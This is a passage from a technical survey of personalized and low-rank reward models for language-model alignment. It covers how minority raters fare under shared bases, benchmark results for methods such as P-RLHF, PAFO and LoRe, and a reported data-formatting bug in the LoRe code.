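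Both the group's share of the population and its number of members matter. If the 5% group grows along with the population to 500 raters out of 10,000, the difference needed to find it falls from 2.2 to 1.2 standard deviations. If the group stays at 50 while the developer recruits 9,000 more majority raters, the difference needed rises to about 3.8.

The threshold can be compared with the trade-off because $\sigma^2$ is about $c/n$. Suppose that $\delta$ lies entirely outside the majority's basis. A 5% group's direction becomes visible once $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ exceeds $4.7c/n$, but a member does better with a separate model only above $45c/n$. Between these limits, the pooled data reveal the direction but no member has enough data to learn it alone, so this is where adding it to the basis helps the group most. The two limits are equal for a group of about five raters in 1,000, whatever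 the number of comparisons. Raters in smaller groups have to rely on their own data.

A direction that passes the threshold must still rank among the top $K$ to enter the basis. The numbers are only a guide, because low-rank reward models fit all raters jointly instead of running PCA on separate estimates, and their noise varies across raters and directions.

### What theory guarantees to raters who share

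Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, analyse joint fitting under the Bradley–Terry model. Each of $N$ parties, which can be people or groups, has its own reward vector in a shared space of $K$ directions. Up to a constant, the squared error for every party is at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(K^2 + \frac{dK^2\log d}{N} + \log\frac{N}{\epsilon}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the allowed chance of failure. Without sharing, the corresponding bound grows with $d/n$. For large $d$ and many parties this is a great saving, but in the running example the terms in brackets add up to about 37 before the failure allowance, against 50 for separate models.

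The theorem assumes that every party's vector lies exactly in the shared space, so the off-basis part is zero, and that $n$ is well above $d$. A diversity condition also requires the total weight that parties put on the strongest shared direction to be at most a constant multiple of the total on the weakest. If one party in 100 uses one direction and the other 99 use another, all with equal strength, this ratio is 99. Kang's long-run condition has no such requirement, but rarity reduces accuracy when data is finite.

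### Theory with outlier tasks

Raters who don't fit the shared space correspond to "outlier tasks" in multi-task learning, which estimates many related models together. In *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*, Tian, Gu and Feng (2023) assume $N$ tasks, one per rater, with $n$ observations each. Most tasks follow a linear model whose vector lies in a $K$-dimensional space. Each task's space may tilt away from a common one by up to $h$, where 0 means the spaces are identical and 1 means that some direction is at right angles. The remaining fraction $p$ of tasks are outliers, which may follow any distribution, and the developer doesn't know which tasks they are.

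Two estimators handle this setting. The penalised fit gives each task its own space and penalises its distance from a common one. The spectral method fits every task separately, shortens the longest vectors, and takes the top $K$ directions by singular value decomposition. When all reward vectors have similar lengths, these are the bounds on the error for the sharing tasks, without constants and logarithms:

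| Method | Error (not squared) |
|---|---|
| Separate models | $\sqrt{d/n}$ |
| Penalised fit | $K\sqrt{d/(nN)} + K/\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{K}\,h + pK^{3/2}\sqrt{d/n}$ |
| Spectral method | $\sqrt{dK/(nN)} + \sqrt{K/n} + h + \sqrt{pK}$ |
| Lower bound for any method | $\sqrt{dK/(nN)} + \sqrt{K/n} + h + pK/\sqrt{n}$ |

In the last three rows, the error is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, the rate for separate models. The lower bound has the same structure as the trade-off for one rater. The square of $\sqrt{K/n}$ is the noise in the $K$ weights, and $h$ acts like an off-basis part, which more data per rater does not reduce. The term $\sqrt{dK/(nN)}$ is the error from estimating the basis, which is small when there are many raters.

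The terms with $p$ measure how much the outliers worsen the estimates for everyone else. For the penalised fit, sharing helps only if $p$ is well below $K^{-3/2}$, which is about 9% for $K=5$. The spectral method's outlier term, $\sqrt{pK}$, does not shrink with more comparisons.

Both methods limit the damage with a final step that refits each rater's vector to the rater's own data, with a penalty of $(\gamma/\sqrt{n})\lVert\theta-\hat\theta_{\text{shared}}\rVert$ for moving away from the shared fit. In the linear approximation, the result stays exactly at the shared fit if the rater's own fit is closer to it than $\gamma/\sqrt{n}$, because the penalty uses the distance instead of its square. Otherwise the result moves towards the rater's own fit and stops $\gamma/\sqrt{n}$ short of it. With $\gamma=\sqrt{d+\log N}$, which Tian and colleagues use for the penalised fit in their simulations,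 the squared error in the running example at 225 comparisons is about 0.02 for a rater inside the basis. For the rater with an off-basis part of squared length 1, it is about 0.29, compared with 1.02 for the shared basis alone and 0.22 for a separate model.

Outliers that follow their own linear model get an error of about $\sqrt{(d+\log N)/n}$, essentially what they would get if fit alone. Outliers that follow no such model get no guarantee. Tian and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee every task a better rate. This lower bound applies to worst cases in which an outlier's vector has no structure to exploit. Members of a small group with a common taste resemble each other, so a method that found the group could do better for them.

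The theorems require more data than most raters supply. They need $n$ to exceed a large constant times $d+\log N$, so 15 comparisons at $d=50$ are too few. The penalised fit can work with about $K+\log N$ observations, but it then loses the protection of the separate-model rate. For logistic models, which include Bradley–Terry, its requirement rises to a constant times $K(d+\log N)$. In the running example, that is 285 comparisons before multiplying by the constant, so even 225 would be too few.

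Raters with stronger preferences also gain less from sharing, because a mistake in the basis increases a rater's error in proportion to the length of their vector. Tian and colleagues simulated ten tasks with vector lengths from 0.5 to 5 and found a correlation of about 0.98 between length and error for the sharing methods. The error of separate models did not depend on length.

Another of their simulations shows that a few outliers can spoil a shared basis. When only 2% of tasks were outliers, every method tested except their own two did no better than separate models on the sharing tasks. These outliers were extreme, however. In the setting with $d=50$, $K=5$ and 100 tasks, an outlier's vector had an average squared length of 150, while all 98 sharing tasks together put a squared weight of about 131 on each shared direction. By the squared-weight rule, a single outlier could therefore take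 up one of the five directions. A person with unusual tastes of ordinary strength would not have this effect.

Tian and colleagues also tested the methods on real smartphone sensor data from 30 volunteers, predicting whether each was sitting or lying down rather than standing or walking. Separate models were wrong 1.66% of the time, and the penalised fit was wrong 1.25% to 1.36% of the time, depending on $K$. These are averages over the volunteers, so sharing could have made predictions worse for an individual.

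### Letting outlier directions into the basis

Huang, Feng and Ying (2025), in *Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination*, do not use a fixed $K$. Their method, RAS, fits each task separately, keeps every direction whose singular value exceeds a noise threshold, and then applies the same refitting step. A strong outlier direction joins the shared directions in the basis instead of replacing one of them.

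In simulations by Huang and colleagues, RAS beat separate models on the sharing tasks even when 80% of the tasks were outliers. The outliers' weights spanned a range ten times as wide as that of the sharing tasks' weights, and when the outliers had few directions, RAS generally found both those directions and the shared ones. When the outliers' weights were instead a tenth as large as the sharing tasks' weights, RAS kept only the shared directions.

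The RAS cut-off is much stricter than the detection threshold. In the simulations it is $2.5\sqrt{(d+N)/(nN)}$, which keeps out nearly all noise. With 1,000 raters and 50 entries, it would exclude a 5% group's own direction until the group's weight on it reached about 10.5 noise standard deviations, although the direction becomes detectable at 2.2. Between those two weights, RAS discards evidence of the group's taste that is present in the data.

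Huang and colleagues plot the error only for the sharing tasks. Their theorem gives outliers the same error rate as fitting separate models, though outliers whose directions enter the basis should do better. The theory uses structure the outliers have in common to limit the harm to other tasks, but the paper does not measure whether that structure helps the outliers themselves.

### When the outlier is a person

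Huang and colleagues use "outlier", "contaminated" and "adversarially attacked" interchangeably. Their examples include miscalibrated sensors and mislabelled samples, where a method should ignore the bad data. But one example groups "erroneous or atypical" medical centres, and an atypical centre may be recording its patients correctly. Similarly, a rater with unusual values may be reporting them accurately. Zhong and colleagues instead start from the view that disagreement may be genuine, not noise around one objective, and they record which party made each comparison.

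If the outliers are corrupted data, the error on the remaining tasks is the right way to judge a method. But when the outliers are people, a method can have low error on the remaining tasks and still represent some raters badly, so a fair test also has to report the error for those raters.

Steps that protect a shared basis from a few corrupted vectors can also drop a small group's direction, because they reduce the intensity that would have kept it in the basis. The spectral method of Tian and colleagues shortens the longest vectors to a chosen quantile, and they suggest shortening 5% of them when the number of outliers is unknown. Suppose 4 raters in 100 put a weight of 5 on an unusual direction and the other 96 put a weight of 1 on a common one. The squared weights sum to 100 for the unusual direction and 96 for the common one, so the unusual direction ranks first. After shortening, the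 4 raters each have a weight of 1, and their squared weights sum to only 4.

A developer can't tell from the comparisons alone which treatment is right, because someone who sincerely prefers blunt answers and someone who pretends to, in order to shift the model, can make the same choices. Telling them apart takes outside evidence, such as who the raters are and how the developer recruited them.

The separate-model rate protects an unusual rater who has made thousands of comparisons, but it helps little for one who has made 15. With so few comparisons, the refitting step usually leaves the rater's vector at the shared fit, so the model represents their preferences as the nearest mixture of other people's.

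## Experiments with simulated raters whose preferences are rare

Researchers can't directly measure the part of a real rater's preferences that lies outside the model's basis, because they don't know the rater's true reward vector. If a model predicts only 60% of someone's choices, the cause may be a direction missing from the basis, too few comparisons, or inconsistent choices by the rater. With simulated raters, researchers write the reward function and generate choices from it, so they know in advance which raters are rare and what a perfect model would predict.

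### How researchers build the raters

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark usually called Personal-LLM in *PersonalLLM*. They collected 10,402 open-ended prompts, generated eight responses to each with strong language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and scored every response with ten existing reward models. A simulated rater is a set of ten non-negative weights that sum to one, and the rater's reward for a response is the weighted sum of that response's ten scores.

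The benchmark's simulated raters follow a low-rank reward model with $K=10$ and the simplex constraint. A basis containing the ten reward models would represent every rater exactly, so a rater has an off-basis part only if the fitted model has too few directions or can't reproduce the ten reward models from its own embeddings.

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly they spread. A large $\alpha$ gives all raters similar blends of the ten reward models, while a small one puts nearly all of each rater's weight on a single model. Zollo and colleagues use $\alpha=0.05$ in their main experiments and note that at 0.01 the raters cluster very tightly around the ten original models.

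The other benchmark, Domain-Specific Preference (DSP), originally had no raters. In *Everyone Deserves A Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer 13,000 instructions as a practitioner in each of four fields: academia, business, entertainment, and literature and art. They kept each instruction's original answer as a fifth, "normal" style. In each field's comparisons, the response written for that field always beats the responses written for the others.

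Zhao and colleagues turned these styles into a population for *PAFO*. They simulate 500 raters, each of whom always prefers one style, and each rater makes 20 comparisons between a response in that style and a random one of the other four:

| Preferred style | Share of raters | Raters | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academy | 60% | 300 | 6,000 |
| Business | 25% | 125 | 2,500 |
| Entertainment | 5% | 25 | 500 |
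| Literature | 5% | 25 | 500 |
| Normal | 5% | 25 | 500 |

The last three types are the minority. The support rate of a rater is simply the share of raters with the same type.

On Personal-LLM, Zhao and colleagues simulate 100 raters with 20 training and 20 test comparisons each. Each comparison pairs the rater's favourite of the eight responses with their least favourite. A rater's support rate is the average share of the other raters who agree with those choices, and the 15 raters with the lowest support rates form the minority. The experiment uses $\alpha=0.001$, a tenth of the value at which the raters already cluster tightly. The population is therefore effectively ten groups of about ten near-identical raters, and the 15 minority raters are probably copies of one or two reward models that disagree with the rest. Both benchmarks therefore test small groups with a common taste, and neither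 includes a rater whose preferences nobody else shares.

These raters also never contradict themselves, whereas Dong and colleagues doubt that people are more than 90% consistent. As evidence that their simulated population is realistic, Zollo and colleagues report its answers to multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys. The distribution of those answers matched the public's with a score of 0.839 out of 1, higher than any language model scored in the original study of those surveys. But a population can match the overall distribution of opinion even if none of its members resembles a real person.

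A common alternative is to ask a language model to answer as a described person would, but this produces too little disagreement. When Zollo and colleagues did this with 500 personas, one response won a majority of votes on nearly 90% of prompts, compared with about half for their own raters. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants to talk to four chatbots and had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. The simulated participants reproduced the overall ranking of the chatbots, but they predicted individual judgements far less well than the participants' own consistency would allow. They were also much more alike than the real participants, so this kind of simulation loses the individual differences that research on rare preferences depends on.

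### One dissenter among eight raters

Dong and colleagues use a simpler version of Personal-LLM with eight raters, each of which is a single reward model. The majority vote matches a rater's choices between 33% and 93% of the time, depending on the rater. Rater 8, at 33%, is a minority by their majority-vote test. Most of the benchmark's disagreement may come from this one rater, which dissents on 67% of the pairs. At least one rater dissents on 87% of the pairs, but three or more dissent on only 16%.

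The other two datasets, P-SOUPS and TL;DR, contain no minority rater. In TL;DR, where five real annotators compare summaries of Reddit posts, the majority vote correctly predicts each annotator's preference 81% to 87% of the time.

They compared eight methods on Personal-LLM, most of them built on the language model LLaMA-2-7B. The last column averages their published accuracies for raters 1 to 7:

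| Method | What it does with the rater | Rater 8 | Other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained reward model | Nothing, and has no training on these raters | 40% | 65% |
| Single reward model | Nothing, trains on everyone's comparisons | 35% | 77% |
| Conditional model | Puts the rater's ID in the prompt | 36% | 79% |
| Retrieval | Shows a language model the rater's three most relevant comparisons | 60% | 47% |
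| Variational preference learning (VPL) | Compresses the rater's comparisons into a hidden variable | 35% | 77% |
| Group preference optimization (GPO) | Trains a small network to generalise from a few examples | 81% | 71% |
| Personalized reward model | Learns an embedding for each rater | 57% | 88% |
| Separate reward models | Trains one model per rater | 71% | 82% |

The personalized reward model shares most of its parameters between raters. Compared with separate models, sharing raises accuracy by six points on average for the seven conventional raters but lowers it by fourteen points for rater 8. The method has the best average accuracy in the study despite this loss. Its accuracy for rater 8 is 57%, while a rule that always picks the response the majority rejects would be right about 67% of the time.

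VPL's accuracy matches the single model's to two decimal places for all eight raters, which suggests that its hidden variable carried no usable information about the raters. GPO did best for rater 8 but scored 46% and 49% for two of the others, so its success with rater 8 may be partly luck. The study has only one minority rater, which is a reward model rather than a person, so it can show that sharing may hurt a minority rater but not how often this happens.

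The personalized model improved relative to separate models as the amount of data grew. On P-SOUPS, separate models led by 74% to 55% with 1,000 training samples, but the personalized model led by 86% to 80% with 50,000. On Personal-LLM, the two methods tied at 74% with 1,000 samples, and the personalized model led by two points with 100,000. This differs from the trade-off for a known basis, which predicts that sharing helps most when data are scarce. Here the personalized model also had to learn what separates one rater from another, and until it did, opposed preferences cancelled out.

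Dong and colleagues also tested new raters who supplied 30 to 300 comparisons. Giving each one the model of the most similar existing rater produced 73% to 75% accuracy, about the same as the single model's 74%. This method is a crude version of the nearest mixture, with only one component. GPO reached 83% with 30 comparisons and 85% with 100, matching separate models trained on the full data.

Training the models to fit these raters also made them pick safer responses less often. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the pre-trained model picked the safer response 92% of the time, compared with 82% for the separate models after training on P-SOUPS. The paper calls this drop a "personalization tax". However, the single model trained on the same data fell further, to 70%, so much of the drop seems to come from the preference data and not from treating raters separately.

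### What happens to a 5% group

Zhao and colleagues train on only 20 samples per rater, whereas Dong and colleagues had tens of thousands. Twenty samples are too few for separate models to work, so the question is whether a shared model learns the preferences of small groups. Zhao and colleagues associate rare preferences with scarcer, noisier data, but their benchmarks don't include such data. Every rater makes the same number of comparisons and never errs, so minority raters differ only in that few others share their preferences.

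On DSP, a model that ignores the rater should give each style a reward equal to the logarithm of the number of raters who prefer it. Academy raters outnumber literature raters by 300 to 25, so across the whole dataset an academy response beats a literature response 12 times out of 13. The number of raters determines the win rate for every other pair of styles in the same way, and this reward fits all the pairs exactly. Under it, a literature rater's favourite style loses to academy and business and ties with the other two minority styles, so accuracy for literature raters is 25%. Accuracy for majority raters is about 93%.

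Plain Bradley–Terry training comes out near this pattern, with 31.5% for the minority and 78.8% for the majority. Both figures are closer to 50% than the calculation gives, as one would expect if the model sometimes mistakes one style for another. These are the results for all the methods, which use the language model Qwen3-4B as their base:

| Method | DSP minority | DSP majority | Personal-LLM minority | Personal-LLM majority |
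|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 31.5% | 78.8% | 56.7% | 87.9% |
| VPL | 30.9% | 77.2% | 50.3% | 86.7% |
| GPO | 33.7% | 78.2% | 34.0% | 88.8% |
| P-RLHF | 69.7% | 78.4% | 70.3% | 89.3% |
| P-RLHF with regularization | 69.1% | 79.0% | 71.3% | 90.1% |
| P-RLHF with reweighting | 72.7% | 76.4% | 73.3% | 90.1% |
| PAFO | 74.5% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 91.1% |

VPL and GPO are personalized methods, but on DSP they do no better than a model that ignores the rater, and on Personal-LLM they do worse for the minority than plain training does. GPO scores 34% for that minority, compared with 81% for rater 8 in the study by Dong and colleagues. So an architecture that can adapt to a dissenter won't necessarily learn to do so from 20 comparisons per rater.

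The exception is P-RLHF, which Dong and colleagues call the personalized reward model. It learns an embedding for each rater and places it before the model's input text. On DSP, it raises minority accuracy by 38 points and leaves majority accuracy almost unchanged. Whether personalization protects or harms minority raters therefore depends on whether training makes the model use the information about the rater.

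Zhao and colleagues also fit a straight line to accuracy against support rate. For plain training on Personal-LLM, the slope is 0.77, so accuracy rises by about 7.7 percentage points for every ten-point increase in a rater's support rate. P-RLHF lowers the slope to 0.52.

### Training specialists, then merging them

Zhao and colleagues propose a remedy called PAFO, which starts from P-RLHF and adds a few of the rater's past preferred responses to the input. PAFO first trains this model on all the data. The resulting model leans towards common preferences and serves as the specialist for the majority. PAFO then trains it further on only a minority group's comparisons to produce a specialist for that group.

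The next step, distillation, trains a single student model to imitate the specialists. For each comparison, the specialist for that rater's group supplies a margin $m_T$, the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other. The student has its own margin $m_S$ for the same pair, and the distillation loss is the cross-entropy between $\sigma(m_T)$ and $\sigma(m_S)$. The full loss combines this with the ordinary one:

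$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAFO}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a mixing weight, unrelated to the Dirichlet parameter. The student starts as a copy of a minority specialist. It receives the rater's embedding and history but never the group label, so the finished model does not need the label.

The distillation term raises the student's margin in proportion to $\sigma(m_T)-\sigma(m_S)$, the gap between the probabilities that the specialist and the student assign to the rater's choice. If the specialist assigns 90%, the gap is 0.4 for a student at 50% and 0.05 for a student at 85%. The groups with the largest gaps therefore get the most weight, without anyone setting the weights by hand.

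Zhao and colleagues aim for a Pareto improvement, in which at least one group gains and none loses. They prove that each distillation update is a weighted sum of the directions that would improve each group, plus a covariance term. The proof assumes that the specialist gives every recorded choice at least as high a probability as the student does, which can fail for individual comparisons. It also guarantees a helpful update only when the covariance term is small, and they do not report measuring it.

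PAFO performs well for both groups, reaching 74.5% for the minority and 78.7% for the majority on DSP. However, most of the 43-point gain over plain training that the paper highlights comes from P-RLHF. PAFO adds 4.8 points to P-RLHF for the DSP minority and 4.7 for the Personal-LLM minority. One test question asks for three things a person needs in a job hunt, and a literature rater should prefer a rhyming answer to a researcher's numbered list. P-RLHF scored the rhyme 3.77 lower than the list, which implies a 2% chance that the rater would choose it. PAFO scored it 0.66 higher, which implies a 66% chance.

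Accuracy still rises with popularity under PAFO. The method lowers the slope on Personal-LLM to 0.42, so ten more points of support still go with about four more points of accuracy. PAFO still outperformed P-RLHF when the share of raters that training treats as the minority was changed to 10% or 20%. As the mixing weight increased, minority accuracy rose and then fell, while majority accuracy barely changed.

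### How much better than reweighting

The two simpler fairness methods in the table also start from P-RLHF. Regularization adds a penalty for differences in reward between raters. Reweighting multiplies the loss on minority comparisons by a constant.

On DSP, reweighting raises minority accuracy by three points and lowers majority accuracy by two. On Personal-LLM, reweighting and regularization each raise accuracy for both groups, so they also meet the Pareto standard there. PAFO beats reweighting by 1.7 points for the Personal-LLM minority, but that is 5 of 300 comparisons (15 raters with 20 test comparisons each), which is too few to separate the methods. PAFO has a clearer advantage on DSP, where it matches reweighting's gain for the minority without lowering majority accuracy.

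The reweighting baseline is also weak. Zhao and colleagues try weights of only 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, although a 15% minority would need a weight of about 5.7 to count as much in the loss as the other 85%. They select the weight that harms the majority least while still improving the fairness measures. The experiment doesn't show how much a larger weight would help the minority or harm the majority.

Their ablation, which removes parts of the method one at a time, shows what is at stake for the majority:

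| Model | DSP minority | DSP majority | Personal-LLM minority | Personal-LLM majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF | 69.7% | 78.4% | 70.3% | 89.3% |
| Minority specialist alone | 82.7% | 49.4% | 86.7% | 74.5% |
| Specialist distilled from the majority model only | 69.6% | 78.9% | 71.3% | 90.3% |
| PAFO | 74.5% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 91.1% |

The minority specialist greatly improves accuracy for the minority but severely lowers it for the majority, to chance on DSP. If the specialist then learns only from the majority model's margins, accuracy for the majority recovers, but the minority loses nearly all of its gain. PAFO's merged model keeps 37% of the specialist's gain over P-RLHF for the minority on DSP and 29% on Personal-LLM.

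The specialists depend on group labels, which are readily available in a simulation. On Personal-LLM the labels come from the support rate. Computing it requires every rater's opinion of every other rater's comparisons, which the simulation can supply because all the reward functions are known. A developer with 20 comparisons from each real rater would have to estimate the groups from the same sparse data that made the minority hard to learn. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check their findings with human raters.

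### Imbalance is not the same as low rank

These experiments show that a flexible model can neglect small groups. PAFO raises minority accuracy without lowering the majority's, so the neural network could represent both groups' preferences, and the loss used in ordinary training caused the neglect. The audit provides little evidence about the effects of a basis that is too small, because none of the audited methods is limited to a fixed basis. In P-RLHF, for example, a deep network processes the rater's embedding together with the text.

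The DSP population can show how different the two failures are. Suppose each rater gives a reward of 1 to their own style and 0 to the others. Only differences in reward matter, so the five types need four directions, and a linear model with $K=4$ and signed weights fits every rater. Under the squared-weight rule, the four directions have total weights of about 252, 98, 25 and 25. The two large ones separate academy and business from each other and from the other styles, and the two small ones separate the three minority styles from one another.

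With $K=2$, the best fit represents every majority rater exactly. It places a literature rater's favourite above academy and business but level with entertainment and normal, which gives an accuracy of 75%. The missing 25 points come entirely from confusing the minority types with each other. A model that ignores the rater scores 25% for the same people, because it applies the majority's taste to them. The audit's 31.5% therefore does not estimate how a low-rank model would treat them. Measuring the effect of rank would require an experiment that holds the group sizes fixed and varies $K$, which neither Dong and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues ran.

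A small test of this kind appears in the paper that introduced P-RLHF, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. One version of their method builds each rater's embedding as a mixture of $K$ shared embeddings. They took the ten most active annotators in the Reddit summary data and replaced their choices, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. They then fine-tuned a language model on these choices and counted how often it ranked the two summaries as each rater would:

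| Model | Majority (7 raters) | Minority (3 raters) |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 74.8% | 25.1% |
| Shared embeddings, $K=2$ | 82.3% | 51.2% |
| Shared embeddings, $K=5$ | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| Separate embedding per rater | 89.3% | 94.4% |

Reducing $K$ from 5 to 2 lowered accuracy by 7 points for the majority and 44 points for the minority. The part of the raters' preferences that lies outside the basis is not the obvious explanation, because the raters have only two tastes and two shared embeddings should be enough to represent them. In a linear reward model, a single signed direction for length would be enough. Li and colleagues report that accuracy rose much more slowly during training with $K=2$, which suggests that the right mixture was hard to find. In the linear control of Eldagla and colleagues, by contrast, two directions were enough.

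Results at $K=2$ also varied widely among the three minority raters, with a standard error of 9.3 points, so the average of 51.2% does not describe a typical one. With $K=5$, or with 40 annotators of whom 14 preferred shorter summaries, the minority did slightly better than the majority. These raters were far easier to serve than those in DSP because they made up about a third of the population and, in the group of ten, each supplied more than 2,000 comparisons.

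## What the data of real raters show

With real raters, researchers have to look for personal preferences indirectly, by fitting weights for each rater and checking whether they predict that rater's held-out choices better than the population direction does. Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable improvement on PRISM and Community Alignment, two public datasets that record who made each comparison. Two other studies report gains from factorized rewards, but neither shows that the gains came from information about individual raters.

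### The two datasets

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Each rater held up to six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two on something connected to their values and two on something controversial. In the first turn, up to four language models answered, and the rater scored each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, and in every later turn the rater scored two responses from that model. The dataset covers 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

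PRISM raters scored responses, so the number of comparisons per rater depends on how researchers turn the scores into pairs. Bose and colleagues had fewer than four training comparisons per rater, the variational factorization described below had about nine, and Eldagla and colleagues had a median of 15 held-out comparisons for each of 1,029 raters. Raters also wrote their own prompts, so two raters almost never judged the same pair of responses. A model therefore has to estimate their disagreement from choices between different responses with similar embeddings.

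*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset from a study of 15,000 participants in five countries. The paper illustrates that models can't learn certain preferences from data collected in existing ways, which motivated the dataset's design. From the English data, Eldagla and colleagues sampled 200 raters who each had at least 50 usable comparisons, with a median of 225. They trained on about 60% of the data, so a typical rater supplied about 135 training comparisons.

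### Separating shared weights from personal ones

In LoRe, a rater's weights mix what everyone likes with what only this rater likes. Eldagla and colleagues split them into two terms, a method they call Reward Basis Decomposition:

$$w_u = \bar w + \delta_u, \qquad r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

All raters share the population term $\bar w$, and the personal term $\delta_u$ is specific to rater $u$. The weights can be negative, unlike LoRe's. The product $V\bar w$ is the population direction. After training, the researchers can set every $\delta_u$ to zero and measure how much held-out accuracy changes.

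Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss over all comparisons in one pool, plus two penalties:

$$\lambda_{\text{pop}}\lVert V\bar w\rVert^2 + \lambda_\delta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_u \lVert V\delta_u\rVert^2$$

The first penalty shrinks the population direction, and the second shrinks each rater's departure from it. Because the penalties are separate, the model can fit the population closely while shrinking individual departures strongly.

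Eldagla and colleagues chose the learning rate and both penalties on validation data in 33 runs at $K=8$, and kept those settings for every other $K$. Changing the random starting values changed validation accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while changing the penalties changed it by about 0.1. They therefore used the same starting values in every run to avoid selecting settings that had a lucky start.

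The tuned penalty, $\lambda_\delta = 10$, is the largest value in the search and pushes the personal terms strongly towards zero, which could by itself have produced a null result. To check, Eldagla and colleagues varied $\lambda_\delta$ from 0 to 16. The personal terms made no measurable difference at any value, and with no penalty they contributed −0.0012 ± 0.0024.

### What the personal terms add

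On Community Alignment, the pretrained reward model that supplies the embeddings predicts 64.0% of held-out choices. Reward Basis Decomposition does about 3 points better at every $K$ from 1 to 20, and LoRe does about 3 points worse when $K$ is 5 or more. LoRe predicts 99.5% of its training comparisons but only 61% of held-out ones, so it memorises the training data. Reward Basis Decomposition predicts 72.5% of training comparisons and 67% of held-out ones. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the gap to the penalties rather than the number of directions.

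The whole improvement comes from the population direction. Removing the personal terms changes held-out accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, which is indistinguishable from zero. Even the 141 raters with at least 200 comparisons gain nothing from their personal terms, and neither do the 37 with at least 250.

With $K=1$, a rater's personal term can only stretch, shrink or reverse the population direction, so the number of reversals also hints at how often real raters oppose the majority. The term reversed the direction in 13 of 1,000 fits (200 raters with five random seeds each), although the heavy penalty makes reversals less likely.

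Adapting to new raters is the main selling point of low-rank models, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it separately. They trained on 140 raters, froze $V$ and $\bar w$, and fitted only $\delta_u$ for each of 60 others:

| Comparisons from each new rater | Population direction | With personal term | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
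| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adaptation never beats giving the new rater the population direction. With few comparisons, the personal term fits noise.

The results for PRISM are similar. The population direction predicts 63.3% of held-out choices, compared with 59.0% for the pretrained model. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, a direction fitted to one rater predicts that rater's choices no better than one fitted to another rater chosen at random.

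What counts as common also depends on the dataset. The population direction from PRISM predicts 59.8% of choices on Community Alignment, fewer than the pretrained model's 63.6%. The two datasets differ in their prompts as well as their raters, so the drop may not reflect different tastes.

### What the method can detect

A null result is weak evidence if the method can't find personal preferences that exist, so Eldagla and colleagues built 60 simulated raters, each of whom likes some of ten concepts and dislikes others. The raters all judge responses from the same pool of 1,200, and at least two of them disagree on 37% of the distinct pairs. A single direction for everyone predicts 52% of held-out choices, while a rater's own direction predicts 91%, so the method can find personal preferences when they are this strong.

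One signed direction predicted 89% of these raters' choices, while the simplex model stayed at chance. A score that high with a single direction means that the raters disagree mostly along one axis. The test therefore shows that the method can represent opposed raters, but it gives little evidence about raters who care about something the others ignore. Even here, the method matched only about half of the raters to their own direction.

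The other control uses PRISM's own embeddings. Eldagla and colleagues chose a direction, removed any existing preference along it, and added one that pointed in opposite directions for two groups of raters. With 15 comparisons per rater, held-out accuracy was 0.54 without the added preference and 0.83 when the added component was half as long as a typical embedding difference. So 15 comparisons per rater are enough to detect a strong preference that many raters share.

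The paper doesn't state the sizes of the two groups, but they must have been close to equal. At the strongest setting, a rater's own direction predicted 90% of choices, and one direction for everyone predicted 52% to 53%. If one group had included 80% of the raters, a single direction would have matched that group's preferences and predicted about 74% of choices ($0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1$). The control therefore doesn't test whether the method can find a small group, whose direction is much harder to detect.

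The added preference was also very strong. Its component was half the length of a typical vector, whereas in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a vector's component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of its length. This comparison is rough because real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others. Eldagla and colleagues say that the controls don't rule out weaker preferences or ones that the embeddings encode differently.

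### The formatting error in the LoRe code

These results conflict with the much better ones that Bose and colleagues published for LoRe. To compare the two methods, Eldagla and colleagues ran the released LoRe code and found a fault in how it prepares the data. The code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list, so only the rejected responses reached the language model with brackets, quotation marks and commas around them.

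The preferred and rejected responses were formatted differently, so the model could pick the winner of every pair from its punctuation. Held-out comparisons had the same flaw, so testing didn't expose it. All the columns of the shared basis converged on the one direction that encodes the formatting, and held-out accuracy reached about 0.98. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both sides identically, held-out accuracy fell to about 0.59, the same as the pretrained model's. They also discarded the 151 turns, out of 12,999, that had no rejected responses.

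A second fault affected the optional penalty meant to pull the basis towards the pretrained model's reward direction. The code loaded the pretrained model without its final scoring layer and used a column from an internal layer instead, so the penalty pulled the basis towards a direction unrelated to reward.

The 71.0% that Bose and colleagues published on PRISM is no longer valid. They told Eldagla and colleagues privately that the preprocessing fault had affected their numbers. It isn't clear how the fault produced 71.0%. The fault should help any model trained on the same files, because one direction is enough to detect the punctuation, yet the ordinary reward model in the same table scored only 62.5%. The published runs may have used a different version of the data.

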